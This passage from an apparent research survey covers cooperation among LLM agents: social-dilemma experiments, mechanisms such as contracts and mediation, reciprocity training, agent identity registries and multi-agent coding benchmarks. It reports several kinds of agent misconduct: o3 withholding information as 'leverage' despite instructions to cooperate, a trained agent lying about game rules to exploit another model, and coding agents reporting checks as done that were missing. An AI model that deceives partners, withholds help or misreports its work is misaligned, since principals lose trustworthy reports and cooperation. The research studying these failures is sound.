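The instruction to maximise points could explain the drop from 95% to 50%, but Backmann's group gave no such instruction and got the lowest rate, 20%. Half of the partners in their study always defected, which gave the agent good reason to stop cooperating with them. But even if GPT-4o never cooperated with those partners, its overall rate means it cooperated with the others only about 40% of the time. The studies used different prompts and perhaps different versions of the model, and nobody has run them side by side to find out which difference mattered.

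It is also unclear why Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cooperating when it reasoned but o1 did not. Training is the obvious explanation, but outsiders can't see how the developers trained either model. Payoffs can't fully explain how models behave, because *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that some models withhold help even when giving it wouldn't lower their own payoff.

### Famous games and toy payoffs

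Language models are trained on a great deal of text about the prisoner's dilemma, so a model may be repeating what that text says about such experiments instead of responding to the payoffs. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), revised in September 2026, collected the instructions from 576 simulations and asked six leading models to guess what each was about. They were right 65% of the time overall and about 84% for social dilemmas and other strategic games. Older models had recognised fewer experiments in a smaller pilot. When the researchers repeated five well-known simulations under stricter conditions, the reported group behaviour often disappeared or reversed.

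This is a serious problem for anyone who uses language models as stand-ins for people. It is less serious for studying how LLM agents themselves behave, since deployed agents will have been trained on the same texts. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) disguised the repeated prisoner's dilemma as stories, such as talks about trade rules, and the models still wrote strategies from game theory. They concluded that agents will probably approach real situations in the same way. Even in a disguised game, however, a model might recognise the experiment and behave better than it would with real money at stake.

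Researchers can also change a well-known game so that the usual answer is wrong. When the risk in the collective-risk game was set to zero, four of five models still contributed. Their cooperation at higher risks may therefore have come partly from repeating the usual answer, as critics suspected. But the experiment could detect this, so such tests can still be useful when models have memorised the original game.

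Kumar and colleagues also tested whether choices about imaginary points predict how agents do real work. They had the same 41 models work in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget. In one of their games, players draw on a common pool to improve their own work but leave less for everyone else. Models that took more in this game produced reports that were less accurate, less complete and of lower quality. Models that took one standard deviation more scored 0.23 lower on completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.02 lower on accuracy. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for the models' general ability.

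Other games gave mixed results. In a game where the player who makes the least effort determines everyone's payoff, models that made more effort wrote slightly more accurate but less complete reports. Models that took more from a different shared resource wrote less accurate reports of higher quality. Behaviour in games therefore predicts some behaviour at work, but a model that seems more cooperative in a game will not always be a better teammate. All the agents in a team had the same task and budget, so the study provides little evidence about agents that work for rival principals.

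Software bugs may be as serious a problem as either objection. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects the first release of its own benchmark. When the benchmark could not read a model's answer, it recorded a default move as if the model had chosen it. It also compared some choices with the wrong equilibrium. One striking result, that a model's performance collapsed when the game was described differently, came entirely from a zero that the analysis had inserted. Such errors are especially likely with reasoning models, which can reach their output limit before answering. If the default move is defection, this will make them look selfish.

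## Rules that make cooperation worthwhile

An agent that tries to maximize its own points will defect in a prisoner's dilemma, and better reasoning makes it more confident in that choice. Developers could make agents less selfish, but some principals would still prefer selfish ones. The alternative is to change the rules so that even a selfish agent does better by cooperating. Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways to do this: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. All four keep the option to defect and add no points from outside the game.

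An example with two agents, Bill and Rose, can show how each rule works. They get 2 each if both give their caps away and 1 each if both keep them. If only one gives, the giver gets 0 and the keeper gets 3. It wouldn't help if Bill alone publicly bound himself to give, since Rose would then get 3 instead of 2 by keeping her caps.

### Repetition

Suppose Bill and Rose play repeatedly, and after each round they play another with probability *d*. Both give until one of them keeps, and from then on both keep.

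With this strategy, each player gets 2 in every round, for an average total of 2/(1 − *d*). A player who keeps gets 3 immediately but only 1 in every later round, for an average total of 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Giving is at least as good as keeping when *d* is 1/2 or more. At *d* = 0.8, the game lasts five rounds on average, and a player gets an average total of 10 by giving, compared with 7 by keeping.

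The punishment can be temporary. At *d* = 0.8, a defector loses 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 on average over three rounds of retaliation, which is more than the 1 it gained by defecting. But the players must not know which round is the last. If they knew it was the fifth, nobody could punish a defection in that round, so both would keep. Their choices in the fourth round would then have no effect on the fifth, so they would keep in the fourth too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round.

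### Reputation

Many agents will rarely meet the same partner twice. In a reputation system, players change partners every round but can see how each new partner behaved before. If everyone refuses to give to known defectors, the payoffs are the same as when two players meet repeatedly. A player who defects gets 3 once and 1 in each later round, so at *d* = 0.8 cooperating is again worth 10 and defecting 7.

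Judging the record is the hard part. Suppose Rose's record shows that she kept her cap when she met Carl. She was punishing him if he had cheated other people, which the system depends on players to do, but she was cheating him if he was honest. Bill can't tell which from Rose's record alone, so he also needs Carl's record, and perhaps those of Carl's earlier partners. Under a rule called "standing", which uses this information, everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by defecting against a partner in good standing. Players give to partners in good standing and keep their caps from the rest.

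### Mediation

Agents can delegate their decision to a mediator, a third party whose rule both players know in advance. Here the mediator gives both caps away if Bill and Rose both delegate. If only one delegates, it does not give that player's cap away.

| Bill's payoff, Rose's payoff | Rose gives | Rose keeps | Rose delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill keeps** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
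| **Bill delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Bill never gets less by delegating than by keeping his cap, and he gets 2 instead of 1 if Rose delegates too. He can therefore delegate without trusting her. This depends on the mediator's rule. If the mediator gave Bill's cap away even when he was the only one to delegate, Bill would get 0 whenever Rose kept hers.

### Contracts

Bill and Rose could also sign a contract under which anyone who keeps their cap pays the other 1.5. If Rose keeps hers and Bill gives his, her payoff falls from 3 to 1.5 and his rises from 0 to 1.5. If both keep theirs, the payments cancel out.

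| Bill's payoff, Rose's payoff | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Bill keeps** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Giving is now better by 0.5 whatever the other player does, so cooperation strictly dominates defection. Any payment above 1 would have this effect, because a player gains only 1 by keeping. If both cooperate, neither pays, but both must believe that someone would collect the payment from a player who defected.

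### What the theorem guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can support cooperation in a wide range of games. Their theorem applies to any game in which players choose once and at the same time. If some outcome, such as both players giving, is better for every player than a Nash equilibrium, such as both keeping their caps, then each mechanism has a subgame perfect equilibrium with the payoffs of the better outcome. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, no player could gain by changing strategy at any point in the game, including points the players never expect to reach. This rules out empty threats, because players would have good reason to carry out any punishment they threaten.

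For repetition and reputation to support cooperation, the probability of another round must be high enough, and a reputation system must show full histories, including those of past partners. If players see only a partner's own record, or only the last few rounds, the theorem's guarantee weakens to an ordinary Nash equilibrium, which may rest on empty threats.

The theorem shows that cooperation can be stable, but not that players will reach it. Everyone defecting is still an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. If Rose keeps her cap in every round whatever Bill does, his best reply is to keep his too. If she never delegates, he gets 1 whether he delegates or keeps his cap. If she won't sign the contract, his signature has no effect.

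How much Bill risks by trying to cooperate depends on the mechanism. If he gives and Rose keeps in the first round of a repeated game, he gets 0 instead of 1. If he delegates to a mediator or signs a contract and she refuses, he can still get 1. Mediation and contracts should therefore work better than repetition among players who have no reason to trust each other yet.

### How six models did

Tewolde's group tested the mechanisms with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They put the models together in every combination and told every agent to maximise its own points. They set *d* at 0.8 and showed agents the last three rounds. For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a design, and the agents voted on which one to use.

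The models played four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, three players share a common pool equally after it grows by half. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. Each player therefore wants to name a number just below the other's, until both name 2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a business, which decides whether to share the returns.

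The table puts the average payoffs on a scale from 0, where everyone defects, to 1, where everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, with past partners' records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
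| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contracts and mediation did best on average, as expected from their lower risk. Repetition worked well in the prisoner's dilemma but much less well in the public goods game. One likely reason is that a player in a group of three can punish a free rider only by withholding its own contribution, which also hurts the third player.

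Mediation did worse than contracts largely because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was the best choice and then chose at random anyway to "stay unpredictable". Contracts left less room for such mistakes, because a good contract makes cooperation the best choice whatever the others do. But in a stag hunt added for comparison, contracts were the only mechanism that did not solve the game for GPT-4o and Qwen.

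The models were fairly good at designing rules. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts ensured that no player could do better by defecting. Bad proposals did little harm if the agents recognised a good one, and in most games at least one proposal won every agent's approval.

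The averages don't show how unequally contracts divided the gains. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56. This can happen because contracts move points from one player to another. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. A contract can therefore help the group but leave one agent's principal worse off than if there had been no contract.

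### What happens when the best earners spread

Tewolde's group also used replicator dynamics to simulate people switching to models that earned more. Without a mechanism, this switching lowered average welfare from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition, it raised welfare from 0.59 to 0.99, and with mediation and contracts it raised welfare to almost exactly 1. The researchers did not run this test for reputation, because they could not calculate a separate payoff for each pairing of models when partners kept changing.

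Selection strengthened cooperation because the mechanisms reduced the earnings of agents that defected or played poorly. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen started as one of the highest earners but finished second to last, because its earnings fell as the population changed and left too few agents to take advantage of. This is encouraging for marketplace designers, since people who switch to higher-earning agents would strengthen cooperation. But the simulated population contained only these six models. A company could build an agent specifically to exploit a mechanism, and the study leaves that test to later work.

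### Why reputation did badly

Reputation and repetition rely on the same payoff calculation to encourage cooperation, but reputation did much worse. The problem often began in the first round, before there were any records to read. In that round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all the models except Gemini defected 50–100% of the time, so their next partners saw a record of defection.

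The agents also punished defection without rewarding cooperation. They defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. An agent has little reason to earn a good record if others treat agents with good records worse than agents with none. Punishment can also spread, because an agent that punishes a defector gets a defection on its own record, and its next partner may punish it for that.

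Average welfare fell from 0.32 to 0.23 when agents could also see the records of past partners, although this information should have helped them distinguish punishment from cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that saw only their partner's own record averaged 1.54 points when *d* was 0.7, 1.41 at 0.8 and 1.32 at 0.9. The theory predicts that scores rise with *d*, since a good reputation is worth more when the game is more likely to continue. Long histories may have confused the models. *The Memory Curse* also found that some models cooperate less when they see more of the past.

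Agents with reputations could cooperate with strangers when nobody had anything to gain by cheating. In the stag hunt, they averaged about 4.9 points or more out of 5, so changing partners was not the only obstacle to cooperation.

A record made of gossip may work better. In the main game of *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), one LLM agent can accept a loss to give another a larger benefit, and the two never meet again. After each choice, the recipient posts a public message about it in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Without gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never gave anything, and GPT-4o mini gave 36% of the time. Gossip consistently increased cooperation across the eight models tested, and agents gradually stopped helping persistent defectors.

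Zhu and colleagues also worked out when gossip can support cooperation among selfish players. The game must have no known end, and the weight players give the next round, relative to the current one, must be at least the cost of giving divided by its benefit. In the game with the caps, giving costs 1 and brings the other player 2, so the threshold is again 1/2. If only the two players involved learn what happened, the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect. Even with public gossip, everyone defecting remains an equilibrium, because players can ignore the messages or lie in them.

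Gossip might succeed where bare records failed because a message can include a judgement. If Rose's partner posts that she refused to help a known cheat, Bill doesn't have to work this out from several records. In the same study, a simple good-or-bad label could not fully replace the messages. But the games and models differed from those in *CoopEval*, so the format may not explain the difference in results. Everyone also saw the same messages, which probably matters. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites mathematical work in which well-known reputation rules became unstable when players had private, incomplete and sometimes mistaken information about each other.

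### Why ordinary training leads to greed

Developers could instead train agents to cooperate with those who cooperate back. They already use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and those that earn more reward become more likely. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) applied standard reinforcement learning to Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in three two-player games, and the agents became greedy in all three.

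Suppose Bill's and Rose's agents each give 90% of the time and neither retaliates. Bill's agent averages 1.8 when it gives and 2.8 when it keeps, so training makes it keep more often. Rose's agent learns the same thing. By the time both give only 10% of the time, giving earns 0.2 and keeping earns 1.2, so training still favours keeping. Each agent's average payoff has fallen from 1.9 to 1.1.

The usual training method treats the other agent as a fixed part of the environment. It accounts for the fact that keeping earns 1 more against the partner as it is now, but ignores that keeping will teach the partner to keep too. Reliable retaliation would change what the agents learn, but models that rarely retaliate at the start give each other no reason to cooperate.

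The most complex of the three games was Trust-and-Split, in which two agents divide ten coins each round. Each agent privately draws rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The agents exchange messages and then each claims a number of coins. If the winner takes all ten coins, the pair earns 100, which averages 50 per agent because each wins half the time. If both claim everything, they get five coins each and earn an average of 27.5. The greedy agents told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

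### Training agents to return cooperation

Piche and colleagues adapted a method called advantage alignment to language models. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage alignment adds another term:

own advantage + *β* × (sum of own earlier advantages) × (other agent's advantage)

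Here *β* sets the weight of the new term, and recent rounds count for more in the sum. Suppose *β* is 1 and Bill's agent gives half the time. Giving then earns it 0.5 less than its average and earns Rose 1 more than her average. If Bill's agent has done well recently and its earlier advantages add up to 1, the total is −0.5 + 1 × 1 = 0.5, so training makes giving more likely. If they add up to −1, the total is −1.5 and giving becomes less likely. The agent learns to help partners who have treated it well and to stop helping those who haven't, which is much like the tit-for-tat strategy.

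The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split for three versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. The greedy agent had ordinary training.

| Agent trained for | Against the same kind of agent | Against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's score against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both agents' total reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

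These figures also suggest that a selfish principal would choose a greedy agent. Agents trained for the total reward do very well together, but a greedy agent earns slightly more than they do against such agents and much more than they do against greedy ones. Choosing between the two is a prisoner's dilemma, like Bill and Rose's choice between selfish and impartial agents.

Advantage alignment turns the choice of agent into a stag hunt. If other people use agents trained this way, a principal gets 41.6 by doing the same and 30.0 by using a greedy agent. If other people use greedy agents, the principal loses 1.3 by using an agent trained with advantage alignment instead of a greedy one. On these averages, advantage alignment is the better choice if more than about one in ten of the other agents were trained with it. This threshold is rough because results varied a lot between training runs.

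The researchers also trained new agents to exploit fixed opponents. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning, a small Qwen agent learned to lie about the rules. It claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and the larger model accepted this. Against an agent trained with advantage alignment, the new agent found no way to profit from cheating and learned to cooperate.

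The method is not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs still ended with greedy agents, and with another model, Olmo 3 7B, the output became garbled in all three runs. The trained agents also took some advantage of partners who always cooperated. All the games had two players who met repeatedly, so the study doesn't show whether such agents would cooperate with strangers or in large groups. Prompting an untrained model to play like tit for tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two more complex games.

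### What the mechanisms need outside a laboratory

In an experiment, the software identifies every player, records every move and transfers every payment. Outside an experiment, somebody has to provide these services. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes settings by how much governance the agents share. A company that runs all the agents can impose whatever rules it likes. Companies that share a marketplace can agree on rules, and the marketplace could keep records and hold deposits. On the open internet, no central authority governs all the agents, and a company that deploys an agent may depend on public systems that do not yet exist.

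Repetition and reputation can sustain cooperation only if agents have lasting identities. Suppose Rose's agent can take a new name after every round and others trust newcomers. It can then defect against a new victim each time and get 3 per round. At *d* = 0.8 this is worth 15, compared with 10 for honest cooperation. Other agents could protect themselves by distrusting newcomers, but then honest newcomers would struggle to find partners.

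Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe an identity system that came out of a workshop with 25 participants in August 2026. Each agent would register with a third party and receive an identifier, somewhat like a car's number plate. Other agents would not learn who its principal was, but the registry could trace the principal if the agent caused harm. A separate profile could list the agent's underlying model, the tests it had passed and what its principal had authorised it to do. Agents could skip these checks for small purchases and require them for large transfers. The system could start with existing technical standards and no new law.

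Software agents are harder to identify than people because their owners can copy, split or merge them. If every copy had its own record, an owner could use one copy to cheat and another to trade with a clean record. Hadfield and colleagues therefore want the system to track which agents descend from which. Linking each record to the owner would close this loophole, though a record might still be a poor guide to an agent's behavior after its owner replaces the underlying model.

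Privacy creates another difficulty, because the proposal uses "pairwise" identifiers. In existing login systems, each website sees a different pairwise identifier for the same user, so websites can't combine their records on that user. If agent identifiers worked like that, a victim could still trace a cheat through the registry, and two agents that met again could recognise each other. But Bill's agent couldn't tell that it was about to deal with the agent that had just cheated Carl's. A reputation system would need the registry or a marketplace to link the records kept under an agent's different identifiers.

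The records must also be accurate. A principal could set up fake partners to praise its agent, or pay real ones to criticise a rival. The gossiping agents coped fairly well with false messages because they checked them against their own experience, but an agent new to a market has none.

Someone must be able to collect the payments a contract requires. Hadfield and colleagues note that businesses may hesitate to deal with agents they cannot sue. Lawmakers in Argentina are considering President Javier Milei's bill to let agents operate companies with their own legal standing, and Delaware has introduced a similar proposal. Separate legal standing may be unnecessary, since a court can already hold the person or company behind an agent responsible, and it could let people shift their liability onto the agent. A marketplace could also require deposits. Under the contract with the caps, each agent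 would deposit 1.5 in advance and lose it by defecting, so nobody would need to go to court.

Hadfield and colleagues also suggest limiting agents' access to payment systems so that an agent out of human control could not build up wealth, but strict limits would make it harder for agents to pay one another under a contract. An exception for money that a principal has deposited for a specific deal might allow these payments while still preventing such an agent from building up wealth.

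### The Cooperative AI Foundation and Brookings memo

Governments and standards bodies have begun to treat interactions among agents as a separate risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions work by the US standards agency NIST, Singapore's media regulator and a Chinese standards committee. A more specific programme came from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this field, and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026) reports that 40 experts attended their workshop in Paris. The resulting memo, which the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* summarised in September 2026, recommends action in five areas:

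| Area | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Identify | Standard agent IDs and registries of models |
| Evaluate | Tests of how agents behave with other agents, including conflict and collusion |
| Monitor | Continuous monitoring and automatic containment |
| Report | Ways to report incidents before they spread |
| Incentivise | Liability, insurance and purchasing rules that reward responsible behaviour |

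IDs and incident reports could supply much of what a reputation system needs. Liability rules could work like the contract with the caps, by making the party that causes harm pay for it. A fine would have to exceed the gain from defecting. If authorities caught only half the offenders, it would have to be more than twice the gain, which with the caps means a fine above 2.

The memo's summary does not propose mediators or contracts between agents, although these did best in the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues. An ID system alone would not change the payoffs. Rose's agent would still gain 1 by defecting unless a court fined its principal or other agents treated it differently afterwards. The models that could see other agents' records mostly failed to reward good behaviour.

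## Failures among agents that share a goal

Contracts and mediators work by removing the gain from defecting, so they don't help agents that have nothing to gain from defecting but still fail to work together. This failure is called miscoordination. For example, a restaurant's buying agent and its bookkeeping agent have the same principal, and both serve it better if the buyer knows the account balance. But the bookkeeper may never send the balance, or the buyer may receive it and still order too much.

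### Help that costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut put ten copies of a model in a simulated company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with pieces that nobody else has. An agent always has two tasks, each of which requires four specific pieces and earns $10,000 when the agent submits it. A public directory lists who holds what. Agents can request and send as many pieces as they like for free, and they keep a copy of whatever they send. They are instructed to maximise the company's total revenue and to cooperate.

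An agent does best by asking for every piece it lacks, sending whatever others ask for, and submitting each task as soon as it has all four pieces. A task then takes two rounds, so ten agents working on two tasks each at a time should complete about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A simple program that followed this strategy completed 204.

Sending a piece doesn't change the sender's revenue, so a purely selfish agent would have no reason to help or to refuse, and an agent that followed its instructions would always help. But Gemini 2.5 Pro reached only 79% of the program's total, o3-mini reached 50%, and o3, a more capable model than o3-mini, reached 17%. Across the eight models, general ability had almost no relation to the results, although eight models are too few to rule out a relationship.

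### Unwilling or unable

A low total could mean that agents withheld information or that they were bad at the job. To find out which, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software sent every request an agent ought to make and the agents had to answer, so poor results suggest withholding. In the other, software answered every request truthfully and the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks, so poor results suggest a lack of skill. The table gives completed tasks as a share of the program's 204.

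| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

o3 clearly had the skill, since it reached 95% when it could count on replies. Its private notes also point to withholding. A keyword search found plans to withhold information or use it as leverage in 39% of o3's notes, and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 note called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had nothing to bargain over. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. It answered others well enough but was bad at asking for what it needed.

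The results for o3-mini are harder to explain. It completed half of the tasks without help but only 17% when software made the requests. It almost never mentioned withholding in its notes, and it still answered about three quarters of the requests. It also began to leave finished tasks unsubmitted, which has nothing to do with helping others. The extra requests may have overwhelmed it, so a low score in this version doesn't always mean that an agent was unwilling to help.

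The researchers then tried two remedies. One was an explicit protocol instructing agents to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit finished tasks immediately. The other was a bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent, a tenth of the value of a task. With the bonus, o3's total rose from 34 tasks to 100, still less than half of the program's total. The protocol raised o3's total by 83% and doubled GPT-5-mini's.

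The paper treats the protocol as a fix for lack of skill and the bonus as a fix for unwillingness. GPT-5-mini doesn't fit this account, because the paper classes it as unwilling, yet it gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. The protocol included an explicit instruction to answer requests, so it may have worked partly by clarifying what "cooperate" meant. A company that runs all the agents on a team can add such an instruction for free, and should probably try that before paying for help.

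Some models also did better when they knew less about their colleagues. GPT-4.1-mini more than doubled its small total when the researchers hid the other agents' revenues, public notices and the agent's own earlier notes. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 15% fewer tasks under the same conditions, perhaps because it had used that information to plan. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect in groups of 9 to 25 agents. When agents could see each colleague's model family, they split into factions by family, though the task didn't reward this. Arbitrary labels had the same effect, which disappeared when the researchers removed the labels.

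### Two programmers and one program

Software development is a harder test, because developers can help each other in good faith and still produce code that doesn't fit together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks, based on 12 open-source libraries, in which two agents must add different features to the same program. In one task, both agents have to change the code that saves images, one so that images can be altered and the other to add backups.

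The researchers confirmed that the features are compatible by writing a joint solution for each set and checking that it passed all the tests. But the features overlap, and in 77% of tasks the separate model solutions conflict. Each agent works on its own copy of the program and cannot see its partner's, though the two can exchange messages at any time. Software merges their changes at the end, and the pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features.

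| Model | One agent adds both features | Two agents add one each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 of 652 (48%) | 183 of 652 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 of 652 (47%) | 168 of 652 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 of 652 (36%) | 91 of 652 (14%) |

Pairs of the two best models succeeded a little more than half as often as one agent building both features. The features were small, averaging 52 changed lines, so a single agent could easily keep track of both. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty.

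In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. If each extra agent added another feature that had to work, and features succeeded independently, the two-agent rate would imply about 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The actual rates were well below these, so adding agents seems to have caused more failures than the extra features alone would explain.

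### Why messages did not help

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which prevented some conflicts. With an ordinary merge, pairs of GPT-5 agents succeeded on 20% of tasks when they could talk and 14% when they couldn't. When the researchers also used software to resolve the remaining conflicts, mostly by keeping both agents' versions of the disputed lines, pairs succeeded on 28% of tasks whether or not they could talk, so the messages had mainly prevented problems that software could fix anyway.

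Messages worked best when they came early and were specific. Among pairs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29% had a merge conflict, compared with 52% of other pairs. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned line numbers more often. But agents can agree exactly on who edits which lines and write incompatible code. In one case, two agents divided up the lines successfully but never discussed what values their code should use.

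Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed runs and assigned each to one of three causes:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong beliefs about the partner | 42% | An agent heard where its partner would add code, then worked as if that code would not exist |
| Broken commitments | 32% | An agent promised a check at lines 100–104 and reported it done, but the merged program didn't contain it |
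| Poor messages | 26% | An agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer |

The percentages are rough, since they come from 50 runs and depend on the researchers' judgement. They still suggest that more communication would solve only part of the problem, because in the largest group the agent already had the information it needed.

The researchers suspect that training contributes to this. Developers train models to distrust claims they can't check, which makes sense when users may lie. But an agent that can't see its partner's code has to rely on the partner's description of it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, giving agents something they can check, such as a copy of the changed lines, may help. Myers also mentions screen sharing and regular checks of how well the code fits together in *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*.

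### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Both studies used models from 2025. Newer models do much better on the coding tasks, but pairs still do worse than a single agent when they can only exchange messages. CooperBench (2026), the project behind the benchmark, reran all its tasks with GPT-5.5 in May. CooperBench's *team harness ablation report* compares more arrangements on 50 of the tasks.

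| Arrangement | All tasks | 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent adds both features | 56% | 48% |
| Two agents with messages only | – | 26% |
| Two agents who can fetch each other's code | 51% | 56% |
| A lead agent and a helper with a task list and shared notes | 61% | 62% |

Two agents that could fetch each other's code did about as well as one agent. But fetching code created a new kind of failure, in which both agents ended up with identical code. This happened in 32% of pairs, often because each agent had copied the other's work and lost one of the features.

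The lead agent solved this by combining the two features itself and testing the result. It took longer than a single agent would have, because it typically worked for another two minutes after the helper finished. The shared notes, which the agents used to pass code to each other, mattered most. Without them, the team completed only 15 of 50 tasks, down from 31, while a single agent completed 24. Removing a formal procedure for requests and responses raised the team's total from 31 to 35, though a difference of four tasks could be due to chance.

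*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 still did worse in pairs than alone. On 47 of the tasks, it succeeded 26 times alone and 13 times as a pair. Pairs using the paper's system, also called Relic, succeeded 28 times. Agents in Relic propose working rules after something goes wrong, and software then enforces the rules they adopt. For instance, the software can block a change to shared code until another agent has reviewed it against current test results.

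In larger software projects with the same model, teams fully met 22% of the groups of requirements when software enforced their rules, and 15% when the rules existed only as text. This fits the earlier finding about broken commitments, because the software blocks violations even when an agent forgets the rule.

Du and colleagues also found that 183 of the 652 original tasks were broken. Excluding them raises GPT-5.5's success rate from 51% to 59% for pairs that share code, and from 62% to 74% for the best version of the team with a lead. The broken tasks probably lowered the scores of single agents too, so they don't explain the gap between single agents and teams.

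Stronger models have since overtaken GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, and they may need less help. But in October 2026, *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) still described agents as unreliable at combining what each of them knows into a joint decision.

### When one agent is enough

A team often looks better than a single agent because it uses more computing power. In a debate, for example, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. Five agents produce ten answers in two rounds, and each agent reads four other answers in the second round. If the original prompt is as long as an answer, the debate processes as much text as 20 separate calls to the model, so comparing it with a single answer is hardly fair.

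Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine studies of agent teams. In one of them, a single answer was right 67% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote among five answers, with no discussion, 74.7%. The debate began with those same five answers, so discussing them gave a worse result than voting on them immediately. Across the nine studies, teams scored about 4 percentage points lower on average than single models that could make several attempts or had a similar budget.

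A simple model in the same paper shows how discussion can do harm. Suppose that in each round, agents with a wrong answer have a 20% chance of switching to the right one, and agents with the right answer have a 5% chance of switching to a wrong one. If a share *p* of the agents is right, a round is expected to add 0.2(1 − *p*) to that share and subtract 0.05*p*. These amounts are equal at *p* = 0.8, so discussion helps a group that starts below 80% and hurts one that starts above it. The model leaves out how the number of others who disagree affects an agent's chance of switching.

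Agents can give each other new information only when they know different things, though agents that all have the same text can still help by thinking about it longer. Suppose three agents each hold a random 0 or 1 and must say whether the sum is odd. Any two who share their numbers can still only guess until they learn the third.

*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) points out that sharing information works only if the message format can carry it, the sender picks out what matters, and the recipient uses it correctly. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, agents with different pieces of the evidence debated four-choice questions and did worse than random guessing. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) found that a single agent with full information almost completed every structure in a building task, but the task became hard when the information was divided among several agents. When one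 agent is allowed to see all the information and can handle it, dividing it only adds work.

### When more agents help

The case for a team is stronger when a job is too long for one agent. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) notes that mathematical arguments for a single agent assume it stays equally accurate as its context (the text it has to keep in view) fills up, but in practice accuracy often falls. The paper cites a system that completed a million-step task without an error by dividing it into single steps. No single agent has come close to completing a task that long without an error.

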